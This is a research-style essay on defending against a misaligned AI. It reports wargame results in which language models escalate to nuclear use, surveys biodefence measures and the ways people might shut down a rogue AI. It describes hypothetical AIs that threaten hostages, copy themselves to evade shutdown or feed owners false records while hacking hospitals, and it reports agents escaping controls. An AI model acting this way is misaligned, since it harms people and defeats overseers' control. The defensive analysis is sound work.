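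Each model played 14 sides, including both sides of its game against itself. The table converts Payne's percentages into the number of sides on which each model reached a given level of escalation.

| Model | Used nuclear weapons on the battlefield, or went further | Threatened strikes on the enemy's homeland, or went further | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
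| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2, both through accidents |

Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when the accident rule raised its already very aggressive moves to the maximum. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent reduced its own level of force only 25 per cent of the time. Payne concludes that nuclear threats seldom deterred the models.

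GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. In games without one, it used nuclear weapons when playing one of its six sides and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them when playing all eight of its sides and won six of its eight games. In some of the deadline games, a model facing certain defeat turned to nuclear weapons at the last moment. Payne cautions that the deadline games also had different plots, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the plot.

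The result fits the earlier point that an attacker who expects to lose anyway has less reason to hold back. If an AI also became less restrained when it expected people to delete it, tests in calm conditions would overstate how cautious it was. But these models were playing presidents about to lose territory or power, and they might not act the same way on their own behalf.

Earlier experiments also found that language models behaved aggressively. According to Payne, several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts in a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in how the researchers described the crisis affected the models' decisions. Payne's games used newer models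 and many more turns. They had no human players, so they cannot show whether people would have been more restrained under the same rules.

None of the experiments described here tested whether a model's choice of weapon changes when the weapon would damage its own hardware. It is unclear whether anyone has published such a test. In Payne's games, the models could lose their countries, but the computers running them were not part of the scenario. A model's willingness to use nuclear weapons in that role does not show whether it would accept the destruction of its own data centre or prefer a weapon that spared it.

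A direct test could offer a model two fictional weapons with the same military effect, one that harms people and another that disables electronics. Researchers would then vary a single detail, such as whether the model's own servers were within range. If the choice did not change, they could add that no copies existed elsewhere, to learn whether the model was indifferent only to losing one site or also to its own survival. They could also say that human technicians maintained the servers, to see whether the model considered its dependence on people. The model might still treat the scenario as a game, or choose what it thought the researchers wanted. The experiment would provide the first direct evidence on an assumption behind the theoretical argument, though it would not show what a future misaligned AI would do.

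## Studies of defences that protect people from pathogens

Nobody yet knows whether a misaligned AI would prefer a weapon that spares its hardware. Protecting people from disease makes sense either way, because masks and clean air also help against natural epidemics and human attackers who use pathogens. But these defences matter more if some attackers cannot fall ill.

### Why defence matters more when the attacker is immune

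Fear of infection may restrain some human attackers, but it would not restrain a self-sufficient AI. One of the few remaining ways to deter such an AI is to make an attack unlikely to succeed, which is called deterrence by denial. In the invented figures used earlier, this AI had an expected gain of 50 from a pathogen and an expected loss of 5. If defences cut its chance of success to a tenth of what it was, the expected gain would fall to 5, equal to the expected loss, and the attack would no longer be worth making. More people would also survive to strike back.

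Defences also weaken threats. In the earlier hostage example, the harm from leaving the AI's server farms alone was 200. If defences cut the threatened harm from 1,000 to 100, the government should act against the farms even if it is certain that the AI would carry out its threat.

However, defences that protect everyone also reduce the harm to the attacker's own side. The AI that needs workers had an expected gain of 50 and a loss of 90. If good defences cut both to a tenth, the gain would be 5 and the loss 9, so the AI should still hold back. That would change only if the attacker's side were much better protected than everyone else.

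### The four pillars plan

*The Four Pillars* (2025), by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, sets out a plan that relies on protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out, early detection, and medicines developed once scientists have identified the pathogen. The first three are meant to keep essential services running until the medicines arrive, and Snyder-Beattie thinks they might be achievable by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. The plan draws on research by Binder and ideas from Shulman. Snyder-Beattie leads the biosecurity team at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

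Snyder-Beattie points out that nobody can list every pathogen an attacker might design. But any pathogen has to enter a body to harm it, and it has to spread widely to cause a catastrophe. A barrier that stops all small particles should therefore work against diseases that do not exist yet.

Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) at RAND reached a similar conclusion in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*. They considered a disease that spreads very fast, one that infects most people before anyone shows symptoms, and one that persists in the environment, and judged physical defences against all three plausible. However, they assumed that governments would act quickly and that the public would largely comply, so they assessed whether the equipment could work but not whether people would use it well.

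### Respirators for the people who keep things running

The lungs are the easiest route into the body for most dangerous pathogens, because people can boil water and wash surfaces but cannot stop breathing. The table gives Snyder-Beattie's figures for equipment that protects the lungs. A protection factor of 100 means that one particle in 100 gets through.

| Equipment | Protection factor | Price of one |
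|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Under 10 | $0.05–0.10 |
| Disposable N95 mask | About 10–100 | $0.50–1 |
| Elastomeric respirator | About 100–1,000 or more | $20–80 |
| Hood with a powered air filter | About 10,000 | $600–2,500 |
| Suit with its own air supply | About 1 million | $2,000–10,000 |

He favours the elastomeric respirator, a rubbery mask whose replaceable filters usually last six months. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*, the United States has about 50 million essential workers, and its national stockpile held about 540 million disposable N95 masks in 2022. If each worker used one a day, the stockpile would have lasted less than 11 days. Supplying them for six months would take about 9 billion masks.

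Disposable masks may also be too weak. ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after disasters, cites an analysis that found N95s insufficient for indoor workers in a pandemic as contagious as measles and as deadly as the 1918 influenza. It warns that fear and illness could keep so many people away from work that vital industries would suffer catastrophically.

Existing stocks of reusable respirators are small. The Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024) recommended that the US government stockpile enough for essential workers, starting with 200,000 for about $10 million. That first purchase would cover 0.4 per cent of the 50 million essential workers. Snyder-Beattie reports that two government departments bought about 2.7 million respirators in 2023 and 2024, enough for 5 per cent of those workers.

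The studies he cites suggest that protecting between 12 and 45 million American workers would keep infrastructure from collapsing. At $50 each, 40 million respirators would cost $2 billion. He hopes to buy 30 million for less than $500 million, or under $17 each. In an interview with the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, he was reasonably confident that the price could fall to $10.

The yearly cost of a mask depends on how long it keeps in storage. In the interview he gave a shelf life of 20 years, so a $10 mask would cost 50 cents a year. A footnote to his written plan gives the usual recommendation as about five years, which would raise the cost to $2 a year. Even $2 is cheap, but a government that counted on 20 years might discover in an emergency that its masks had deteriorated.

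Snyder-Beattie also says that the respirator he recommends fits about 90 per cent of faces without training, although a beard can break the seal. The National Academies state that reusable respirators require fit testing, which would be hard to arrange for millions of people in a few days. Most of the evidence comes from measuring how many particles get past a properly worn mask, which does not show how well a tired worker would keep one on for months. Snyder-Beattie admitted that he had not yet worn his own for a full working week.

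### How respirators could stop an epidemic

Suppose that each infected person would normally infect 10 others. Everyone then wears a respirator that blocks 90 per cent of particles breathed in and 50 per cent of those breathed out. Each case would now infect

10 × (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

others. A thousand cases would lead to 500, then 250, and so on, for about 1,000 further cases before the outbreak died out.

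This assumes that the disease spreads only through the air, that nobody is immune, and that people mix at random. It also assumes that halving the particles a person inhales halves the chance of infection, and that people wear their respirators during every contact that could spread the disease.

If only a share *w* of people wear them, the number settles at

10 × (*w* × 0.1 × 0.5 + 1 − *w*)

With half the population wearing respirators, the reproduction number is 5.25, and the epidemic still grows quickly. The benefit is smaller than it might seem because the people who catch the disease are mostly those without respirators, who breathe it out freely. About 95 per cent of people would have to wear respirators to bring the number below one.

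A respirator helps its wearer even when most other people have none. If an unprotected worker had a 90 per cent chance of catching the disease in a month, a respirator that blocked 90 per cent of particles would reduce that chance to about 21 per cent, and one that blocked 99 per cent would reduce it to about 2 per cent. A stockpile of respirators for essential workers could therefore keep a power station open even if it did little to slow the epidemic outside.

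The respirators that Snyder-Beattie recommends do better than the ones in the example. If two people wear respirators that block 99 per cent of particles in both directions, only one particle in 10,000 gets from one person to the other. He estimates that a person with measles infects at most one other person every four minutes in a typical workplace. With these respirators, the rate would fall to at most one every 40,000 minutes, or about four weeks of continuous contact. Some models have a valve that lets the wearer's breath out unfiltered, so Patel and colleagues recommend respirators that filter exhaled air.

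### Cleaner air indoors

People have to take their masks off to eat and sleep. In the worked example, if everyone wore a respirator for nine-tenths of their contacts, each case would infect 1.45 others and the epidemic would grow. If cleaner air also halved the spread during the unmasked contacts, that number would fall to 0.95 and the epidemic would shrink.

The simplest way to clean air is to push it through a filter. Patel and colleagues recommend giving every vital workplace equipment that provides the equivalent of 2.5 extra air changes an hour, which means cleaning 2.5 times the room's volume of air each hour. If ordinary ventilation already provides one air change an hour, the total rises to 3.5, and the amount of virus in the air from an infected person in the room would settle at about 29 per cent of its previous level. Filtering does less to protect two people talking face to face,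 because the particles reach the listener before the filter can remove them.

Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, damages microbes in the air while barely penetrating human skin. Snyder-Beattie wants it studied more and adopted more widely, but he doesn't think it could be in place everywhere within two years. He sees it as part of a longer-term defence.

For an emergency, he is more interested in glycol vapour, which is used in theatrical fog and kills microbes even at concentrations too low to see. Studies in the 1940s, some of them in military barracks, found that it could reduce airborne pathogens by a factor of about 10,000. He regards that as close to a best case and expects a factor of about 30 in a ventilated building, where the vapour keeps escaping. The United States makes enough of one such chemical each year to treat at least all its industrial buildings and possibly every building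 in the country, depending on how much is needed and how quickly it escapes, both of which are uncertain. He believes the vapour is very safe but thinks researchers should study long exposure before anyone relies on it.

His team has also worked out in theory how people might turn ordinary homes into clean rooms with household fans and improvised filters. When he gave the interview, nobody was working on this full time, and he wanted to hire somebody to test it. Until the method is tested, it deserves much less confidence than a factory-made filter.

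*Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, from rebuilding.tech, argues that the US body responsible for planning countermeasures has spent most of its budget on drugs and vaccines, each for a single disease, and is poorly equipped to invest in air filters, far-UVC or better respirators, which could protect against many diseases.

### Finding an outbreak early

People will not put on respirators if they don't know a disease is spreading. Doctors usually notice a new disease when patients arrive with symptoms they cannot explain, so a pathogen that caused no symptoms for months could infect most of the world before anyone noticed. Metagenomic sequencing can detect a pathogen before symptoms appear by reading all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, and looking for anything unusual.

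The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project in Boston, samples wastewater at more than 20 American sites and has tried collecting nasal swabs from people in busy public places. It found that influenza C, which doctors rarely test for, was as common as influenza A in one Missouri city. This is encouraging evidence that the method finds pathogens nobody was looking for, though influenza C was already known and an engineered virus might be harder to recognise.

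Snyder-Beattie expected that by the end of 2025 the project would be able to detect a new pathogen before it had infected 1 per cent of a population. His target is 0.1 per cent. If infections double every three days at first and slow down as fewer people remain to be infected, half the population would be infected about 20 days after the disease reached 1 per cent, or 30 days after it reached 0.1 per cent. A tenfold improvement therefore gives about ten extra days of warning but takes roughly ten times as much sequencing, so each further gain is much more expensive than the last.

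He thinks a first version could cost less than $100 million a year. Patel and colleagues propose reading 145 billion short fragments of genetic material a day from aircraft waste at ten major international airports, along with swabs from 10,000 volunteers. Either system would help only if people acted on its warnings. One reader of the plan asked how many people would take drastic precautions over a strange signal in the sewage when nobody was ill. This seems harder to answer than the technical questions.

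A Nigerian scientist who replied to the plan pointed out that many places have no central sewage system and that sequencing supplies are too expensive for laboratories like his. A member of the Observatory suggested nasal swabs, which need less sequencing. The problem matters to rich countries too, because a disease that starts where nobody is monitoring for it will reach them later.

Defense One (2026) reports that the US Army is testing field kits that could classify a sample as a known or new biological threat in about a day, whereas sending it back to the United States can take weeks. The kits would help once someone suspected an attack, but they would not replace routine monitoring.

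### Vaccines and drugs

Vaccines against COVID-19 took almost a year to develop. The international 100 Days Mission aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Snyder-Beattie says the omicron variant infected about 80 per cent of China's population in six weeks, so even a vaccine ready in 100 days would come too late on its own. If respirators and clean air slowed such a spread to six months, the same vaccine would reach many more people before they were infected.

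Preparing a vaccine in advance removes the delay, but it is expensive and requires guessing the right disease. The United States bought more than 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine after the attacks of September 2001, for over $1 billion. Snyder-Beattie estimates that this is at least 1,000 times what an attack with the disease might cost. Vaccines that work against whole families of viruses would make guessing easier. In a January 2026 interview with Wiblin, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, said that several were in the later stages of clinical trials. He suggested giving them to armed forces and essential workers before any attack, so that an attacker could not expect society to stop functioning.

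An attacker might still design something that vaccines cannot stop. Scientists have been trying to make an HIV vaccine for 40 years. Snyder-Beattie hopes that drugs will eventually give the defender the advantage, because anything that copies itself has delicate parts that some molecule should be able to disable. Designing, testing and mass-producing such a molecule in weeks is far beyond current practice, and he does not expect this to be possible within the two and a half years he has allowed for the rest of his plan.

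AI companies have begun to offer help with biodefence. *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* promises trusted defenders access to OpenAI's models and support for faster drug development, earlier warning and better diagnosis. It states the company's plans and contains little evidence about results. Moulange thinks the industry has barely started this kind of work.

### Checking orders for DNA

Laboratories can buy custom-made DNA from specialist companies. Many of these companies check each order against databases of known pathogens and toxins, and can refuse or investigate orders that match. This screening is one of the few defences that could stop an attack before anyone falls ill.

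The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) warns that this kind of screening is increasingly inadequate. Database screening can identify only what is already in the database. Moulange described research in which AI tools redesigned a known toxin so that standard screening missed it, although the researchers only predicted that the altered versions would work. AI could also improve screening. Snyder-Beattie argues that recognising a dangerous sequence should be easier than inventing one, so a supplier with similar tools ought to have the advantage. This is plausible, but only for suppliers that use those tools.

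When Moulange gave his interview, the United States required screening for federally funded research, and the European Union was considering a rule as part of its planned Biotech Act. His think tank had calculated that compulsory screening in Britain would be worth the cost even if no other country followed. But an attacker turned away in one country could still try a supplier in another, so the benefit grows as more countries join.

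### Which defences work against which attacker

Some of these measures work whatever the attacker is like, while others depend on what the attacker fears or lacks.

| Measure | Human attacker | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Respirators, clean air, early warning and public vaccines | Reduce the damage | Reduce the damage |
| Checks on DNA orders | Obstruct anyone who needs a supplier | Obstruct an AI that needs a supplier |
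| Identifying and arresting the attacker | Deters people who fear punishment | Probably does little to the AI, but can remove its human helpers |
| A vaccine that the attacker already has | Reduces the attacker's own risk | Makes no difference to the hardware |

Moulange emphasises that even a superintelligent AI would need DNA, a laboratory and people to build a biological weapon, though some of those people might not know what they were making. Each supplier or employee gives defenders a chance to notice the work. An AI with its own robots and laboratories would avoid most of these checks, so they would protect people least from a self-sufficient AI, which also has the least to fear from the disease.

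Scientists can sometimes tell whether a pathogen was engineered, and perhaps by whom. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wants more investment in this work. Moulange notes that American intelligence agencies disagreed publicly about the origin of COVID-19, which made it harder for governments to respond decisively. Better methods would worry a government or criminal expecting to stay hidden. If the attacker were an AI, these methods would mainly help people decide whether to try shutting it down.

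A human group that secretly vaccinated itself would be much better protected than everyone else, so unexplained work on a vaccine could be a warning sign. An AI would benefit from a secret vaccine only if it wanted to keep some of its human workers alive.

### Objections

An attacker could release several diseases at once. This would hardly affect respirators or air filters, which stop particles of any kind, but it would be a serious problem for medicine. If each vaccine had a hypothetical 80 per cent chance of being ready in time, the chance that vaccines against five diseases would all be ready would be only 33 per cent.

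Wiblin raised a broader version of this objection, held by some people who worry about misaligned AI. They expect such an AI to be so capable that no defence against disease could matter. He and Moulange both think this depends on how quickly AI improves. If it becomes vastly superhuman within weeks, it may well find a way round any precaution. If it improves gradually, it will be only somewhat ahead of its opponents at each stage, and each extra obstacle could deter it from trying. It is right to plan for the gradual case, even if it is not certain, because that is the case in which defences can make a difference.

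Snyder-Beattie concedes that his plan could fail if an attacker combined disease with other weapons. Cyberattacks or drones might stop essential workers from reaching their jobs, and he did not design the plan for a pandemic that follows a nuclear war. Stockpiled masks would still work, but air filters need electricity, and vaccine factories need supplies from many countries. He also points out that a conflict with an AI might require more people to leave home than an ordinary pandemic, which is a reason to buy more masks than the usual estimates.

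Slow distribution may be the main practical weakness. The goal is to get respirators to critical workers within 24 hours. One reader doubted that the US emergency agency could do this in a nationwide crisis, and asked whether the $500 million included delivery costs. Another replied that the military's logistics agency could do the work. If infections double every three days, a two-week delay would allow about 25 times as many infections. Storing the respirators at power stations, waterworks and hospitals beforehand would avoid much of that delay, although somebody would have to check and replace them.

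*US Biodefense Policy Under Scrutiny* (2026), an opinion article in Infection Control Today, criticises cuts to pandemic preparedness at the main American health agencies. Masks would cost little by the standards of national defence, but a government that is reducing its preparations seems unlikely to buy tens of millions of them by the end of 2027.

One researcher thought the plan paid too much attention to technology and too little to borders. Islands such as New Zealand kept COVID-19 out for long periods, and places that used this strategy had fewer age-adjusted deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021. Closing borders would work only if the pathogen were detected before the first infected travellers arrived. It could still be valuable against an attacker who wanted to kill everyone, because RAND's study of extinction found that isolated communities were the main obstacle to that goal.

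The hardest case for these defences is mirror-image bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from reversed versions of the molecules that all known life uses. Many scientists, including most of those who once hoped to create these bacteria, now urge everyone not to, because immune systems might not recognise them. Snyder-Beattie thinks this restraint has already made a disaster two to four times less likely. The restraint relies on people sharing the scientists' concern for living things, which a misaligned AI might lack.

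## Studies of measures that would disable an AI

An AI cannot catch a disease, but it does need electricity, chips and network connections, so people might stop it by taking these away. However, people need electricity and communications too, and losing them would start to harm many people before it affected a well-supplied data centre.

### Using a HEMP against an AI

Vermeer's paper on countering a rogue AI covers an extreme case in which the AI has spread around the world or soon will, is about to cause a catastrophe for humanity and the US government, and can function without human maintainers. He considered only measures that the United States might carry out alone, quickly and worldwide. He therefore left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI, though he thinks both are probably critical to any overall strategy.

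According to Vermeer, a HEMP would be viable only if four assumptions held, including that the pulse would do enough damage to the equipment the AI relies on. The shielding measurements described earlier make this doubtful, and he suspects that the walls of large computing sites may shield them especially well. He thinks the pulse might harm the AI more by disrupting its electricity supply.

He also assumes that there are enough suitable weapons. Each explosion would produce a field above 75 per cent of the peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land. Covering a tenth of it would take

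0.1 × 150,000,000 km² / 100,000 km² = 150 explosions

An AI with a working copy anywhere in the other nine-tenths could survive. If people knew exactly which data centres the AI was using, they would need far fewer weapons, but Vermeer points out that they would then have less destructive options.

The third assumption is that the pulse would hurt the AI's plans more than it hurt people's efforts to survive. If the AI had shielded robots, or could restore itself from backups, people would have destroyed the power and communications they needed to fight it. The last is that other nuclear powers would not retaliate. Without advance warning, the explosions would look to them like the start of a nuclear attack.

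These last two assumptions can be combined in a version of the usability condition, with people as the side considering the weapon. Let *d* be the chance that the pulse disables the AI, and *H* the harm people expect from the AI if they hold back. Let *B* be the harm that the pulse does to people, and *W* the additional harm the AI could do if the pulse failed and left them without power. If *r* is the chance of nuclear retaliation and *N* the harm it would cause, the pulse is worth using only if

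*d* × *H* > *B* + (1 − *d*) × *W* + *r* × *N*

Suppose *H* is 1,000, *B* is 300 and *W* is 200, all invented figures. With no risk of retaliation, the pulse would need about a 42 per cent chance of success. A 10 per cent chance of retaliation that did 2,000 units of harm would raise this to about 58 per cent. Nobody knows how well AI hardware would withstand a real HEMP, so we can't say whether its chance of success would come close to either figure.

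Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all four assumptions would hold, especially if the effect had to be global, and concludes that a HEMP may not be a viable option. His reasoning seems sound, because an AI capable enough to justify such a desperate measure would be the most likely to have shielded its hardware.

The other two options in the paper are shutting down the internet and releasing specialised AI tools. The internet has few central points of failure, and a clever AI might find routes around a shutdown that stopped most people from communicating. At best, a shutdown would contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet. The specialised tools would either compete with the AI for computing power or find and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks they are somewhat more likely to work, but they do not exist yet, and a tool independent enough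 to defeat a rogue AI might escape human control too.

He told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" for responding to a rogue AI. His paper recommends prevention above all. It also recommends that countries plan together before any crisis, because coordinated local shutdowns would do less damage than one country acting alone.

### Cutting the power to a data centre

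The Brown University white paper by Colgan and colleagues concentrates on a less extreme case, in which a moderately dangerous AI is running on computers that people can identify. A shutdown could then be valuable, but officials would still have to act legally. In a worldwide emergency they might ignore the law, while a harmless fault would not justify cutting the power.

In their example, a mid-sized company has adapted an AI agent for commercial cybersecurity work. The agent runs on rented computers, and the developer of the underlying model has no control over the adapted version. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and electricity companies, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It also feeds its owners false records, so their monitoring shows nothing wrong.

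People could try several ways of stopping such an agent before cutting its power. The table lists them in the white paper's order, from most precise to bluntest.

| Measure | Who would have to act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer, or the company using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| Disconnect the AI and cancel its passwords voluntarily | Developer or cloud company | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
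| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
| Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or is compromised |
| Force network companies to disconnect the building | Several private companies | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are weak or untested |
| Disconnect the building from the grid | Electricity company, grid operator or government | Backup generators take over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

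If each of the six measures had a 30 per cent chance of failing, and the failures were unrelated, all six would fail less than once in a thousand attempts. But a capable AI could cause several failures together. For example, it could falsify its records so that the developer, the operator and the government didn't realise they needed to act. Colgan and colleagues warn that an AI opposed to its operators would try to cause exactly this combination of failures.

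If private companies refused to help, officials would realistically have to seek a shutdown through the courts, and the white paper calls disconnection from the grid a weak backstop at best. Officials would also have to find the computers running the AI, which are easier to hide than those that trained it. Backup power kept data centres running in the two Virginia incidents described earlier, and it could keep the AI running for days after an order that covered only the grid connection.

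Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that American electricity law makes no provision for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site, or for the possibility that computers in one building could endanger people thousands of miles away.

According to National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*, the federal Department of Energy can order companies to generate, deliver or transmit electricity in an emergency, without notice or a hearing. The law's list of causes includes sudden increases in demand, shortages of electricity, equipment, fuel or water, and "other causes". To use this power against an AI, the government would probably have to argue that a rogue AI was one of those other causes, and that a power to order the delivery of electricity included a power to withhold it. A federal appeals court recently rejected the department's broad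 interpretation of "emergency" in a case about a Michigan coal-fired power station, so officials could not be confident of winning. But the law protects companies that obey an emergency order even if a court later overturns it, which would make them less afraid to comply.

During a heat wave in the summer of 2026, the Energy Secretary used emergency orders to tell data centres and other large customers across a region of 13 eastern states to switch from the grid to backup power (Nilsen, 2026, *Energy Dept. directs data centers to use backup generators during heat wave*). The aim was partly to leave enough electricity for home air conditioning. These orders let the computers keep running on generators, so they are a poor precedent for turning an AI off.

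Delay matters because an AI might use the time to copy itself elsewhere. At 10 gigabits a second, a modest speed for a large data centre, a two-terabyte model would take about 27 minutes to transfer and the 80-terabyte model in Shulman's example about 18 hours, so a court order that took two days could arrive too late in either case. The copy would be useless without enough chips at the other end, but people should still disconnect the network before they cut the power, or at the same moment.

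The white paper's approach is better suited to human attackers who use AI as a tool. The paper distinguishes an AI that has escaped control from one that a person is misusing, partly because authorities can give orders to the person. A court can also threaten that person with prison. But shutting down the AI would achieve little if the attackers already had what they needed from it.

### Threatening another country's AI project

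Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the standoff introduced earlier, might stop a government from building a dangerous AI through threats of sabotage, ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that MAIM may soon exist between major powers, and denies that it is advocating attacks. It contrasts MAIM with an older suggestion that somebody might use advanced AI to destroy all the world's AI chips before an uncontrollable AI could emerge.

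MAIM works only if AI projects remain easy to damage. The paper compares this to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against missiles so that each remained vulnerable to the other. Countries could similarly agree not to fortify their data centres.

A simple calculation shows what the threat has to achieve. Suppose finishing an AI project would be worth *G* to a government, building it costs *C*, and rivals would successfully sabotage it with probability *s*. The government should go ahead if

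(1 − *s*) × *G* > *C*

If *G* is 100 and *C* is 20, rivals need more than an 80 per cent chance of success to deter it. If better chips and software cut *C* to 2, they need more than 98 per cent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that such progress will make any deterrence of this kind temporary. A government could also rebuild after an attack, so rivals might have to repeat the sabotage for years.

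The same work argues that MAIM can deter a government only if its important decision-makers already know about the threat and take it seriously. Attacks on data centres could also escalate into a wider war, though the work accepts that an unrestrained race would carry this danger too. It also suggests that countries might train their AIs to favour national interests and police rivals, which could make the AIs more inclined to seek power. It is unsure how large that effect would be, since countries might train AIs to favour their own interests anyway. In MAIM's favour, slower development would leave more time to solve the technical problems of AI safety.

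*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* explains that an AI project's security must stop criminals and terrorists from stealing the AI while allowing rival governments to watch the project and sabotage it. That would be hard to arrange, because a weakness that lets in a foreign intelligence agency may also let in a well-equipped criminal group, and an escaped AI might use it too.

Even if MAIM works between governments, it would not stop a rogue AI that already exists. Deterrence succeeds when nobody has to carry out the threat, but people facing a rogue AI would have to find and disable enough of its copies, which would be harder to find than a training project. A government can signal that it has stopped a project, but people might have no way to check whether an AI that promised to stop had done so.

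*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends limiting what individuals and groups who might misuse AI can obtain, rather than trying to deter them. The same approach makes sense for misaligned AI, at least until researchers know what would deter it. MAIM could still help indirectly by discouraging a government from training the dangerous system.

### Protecting people without protecting the AI

A power grid that recovers quickly from a HEMP, a solar storm or sabotage would save lives, but it would also restore power sooner to any AI running in the data centres it supplies. Shielding those data centres would help the AI even more, because it would remove one of the AI's reasons to avoid using a HEMP.

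MAIM deliberately keeps AI projects vulnerable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), recommends nearly the opposite. It says the United States should make its AI industry more resilient, so that enemies would gain less by attacking and leaders would have more choices while advanced AI is being developed. This advice makes sense if the main danger is a war between countries, but much of the recommended protection would also benefit an AI that had turned against its owners.

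Countries also have commercial reasons to improve resilience. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) compares competition in AI to a marathon, in which a country that handles AI accidents well could eventually overtake one that developed advanced AI first. Jackson thinks some accidents are inevitable because companies are adding unpredictable AI to already complicated, tightly connected systems. If he is right, keeping infrastructure fragile would be expensive even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

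One way to reduce the conflict is to first protect services that people need and AI systems do not. If waterworks and hospitals could survive a HEMP, an AI would have less reason to use one, because it would gain less and lose just as much. The table compares this with other kinds of protection.

| What to protect | Benefit to people | Benefit to a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Water and hospitals | Large | Small, except by keeping alive workers it needs |
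| Emergency radio and telephones | Large | Small if separate from the internet |
| The main power grid | Large | Large if its data centre can reconnect |
| Data centres | Moderate: payments, records and online services continue | Very large |
| Software that controls water and power | Large | None: the AI has fewer systems to attack |

Hospitals need much less backup fuel than large data centres. A hospital using 2 megawatts, an invented but plausible figure, would burn about 13,000 litres of diesel a day in a blackout. The 100-megawatt data centre described earlier would burn 648,000 litres, enough for about 50 such hospitals. Giving hospitals and waterworks first claim on fuel would therefore use little of the total, and in a severe shortage it would also limit how long a large data centre could run. Governments already set similar priorities. According to BGR's *Heatwaves Push US To Use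 Emergency Energy Backups*, the orders during the 2026 heat wave exempted water treatment, first responders and air traffic control from switching to backup power.

The separation would never be complete, because hospitals keep records in commercial data centres, and payments, transport and telephone calls also depend on them. Ukraine's strikes on Yandex showed how quickly the failure of such sites disrupts ordinary services. A government could require hospitals to keep local copies of essential records and practise working without the network, but doing this for the whole economy would be much harder. The government might leave only the largest AI sites unshielded, but a rogue AI could move to a protected cloud site if it found enough chips there.

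Protecting software involves much less conflict. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends investing immediately in resilience, to limit what an AI could attack if people could not regain control. Better security at a waterworks would do this without making the AI's own computers any safer from a power cut, and it would also help against human attackers. The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* argues that defences that stop a superintelligent AI from doing harm would work whether it was misaligned or was obeying a terrorist, a hostile state or a company trying to seize power. Defence would be difficult because such an AI would be searching for weaknesses in every system at once and might need only a few.

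The power grid is the hardest case, since people and data centres share it. Leaving it fragile would be a mistake, because anyone who used a HEMP or a general blackout against an AI would have little control over the effects. Another severe solar storm could also come at any time, whereas people might never face a rogue AI that a blackout could stop. People who want to be able to cut an AI's power need a reliable switch at its site, which would work just as well on a reinforced grid.

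### Keeping a way to shut an AI down

Politicians and companies have become interested in such switches. A bipartisan bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require technology companies to build shutdown controls into their AI systems. Rep. Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors, argues for urgency in *AI models are escaping their cages*, which mentions that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the government to help build tools to "deliberately pace" AI development.

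Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are already combining several defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop AI agents and cut off their computing resources. They need several because a powerful AI runs on many computers and cannot be shut down by unplugging one. OpenAI changed its response system after AI agents escaped their intended controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI wants shutdowns for severe problems to become fully automatic, with one AI monitoring the written reasoning of others.

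An automatic shutdown could be fast enough to stop an AI from copying itself, but false alarms would also trigger it. If a country had 1,000 data centres, and each had a one-in-100,000 chance of a false alarm each day, one would shut down by mistake about every 100 days. That might be acceptable if the customers' work could move elsewhere, as it did for most customers after the strikes on Amazon's data centres. A false alarm that shut down every site at once would be much less acceptable.

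A shutdown system could also become a weapon. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a compulsory switch would cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. The danger is real if someone can operate the switch over a network, because a hostile government, a criminal or the rogue AI itself could then turn off computers used by hospitals and emergency services, or disable the switch before anyone needed it.

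A manual control inside each building would be harder to abuse on a large scale, because somebody would have to be there to use it. To stop an AI, the control would have to disconnect the network, the grid supply and the backup power at the same time. The law would need to state in advance who could order its use and how quickly a court must review the order. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how to carry out that decision. Regular drills would reveal some of the practical problems, including whether the people on duty would obey an unexpected order.

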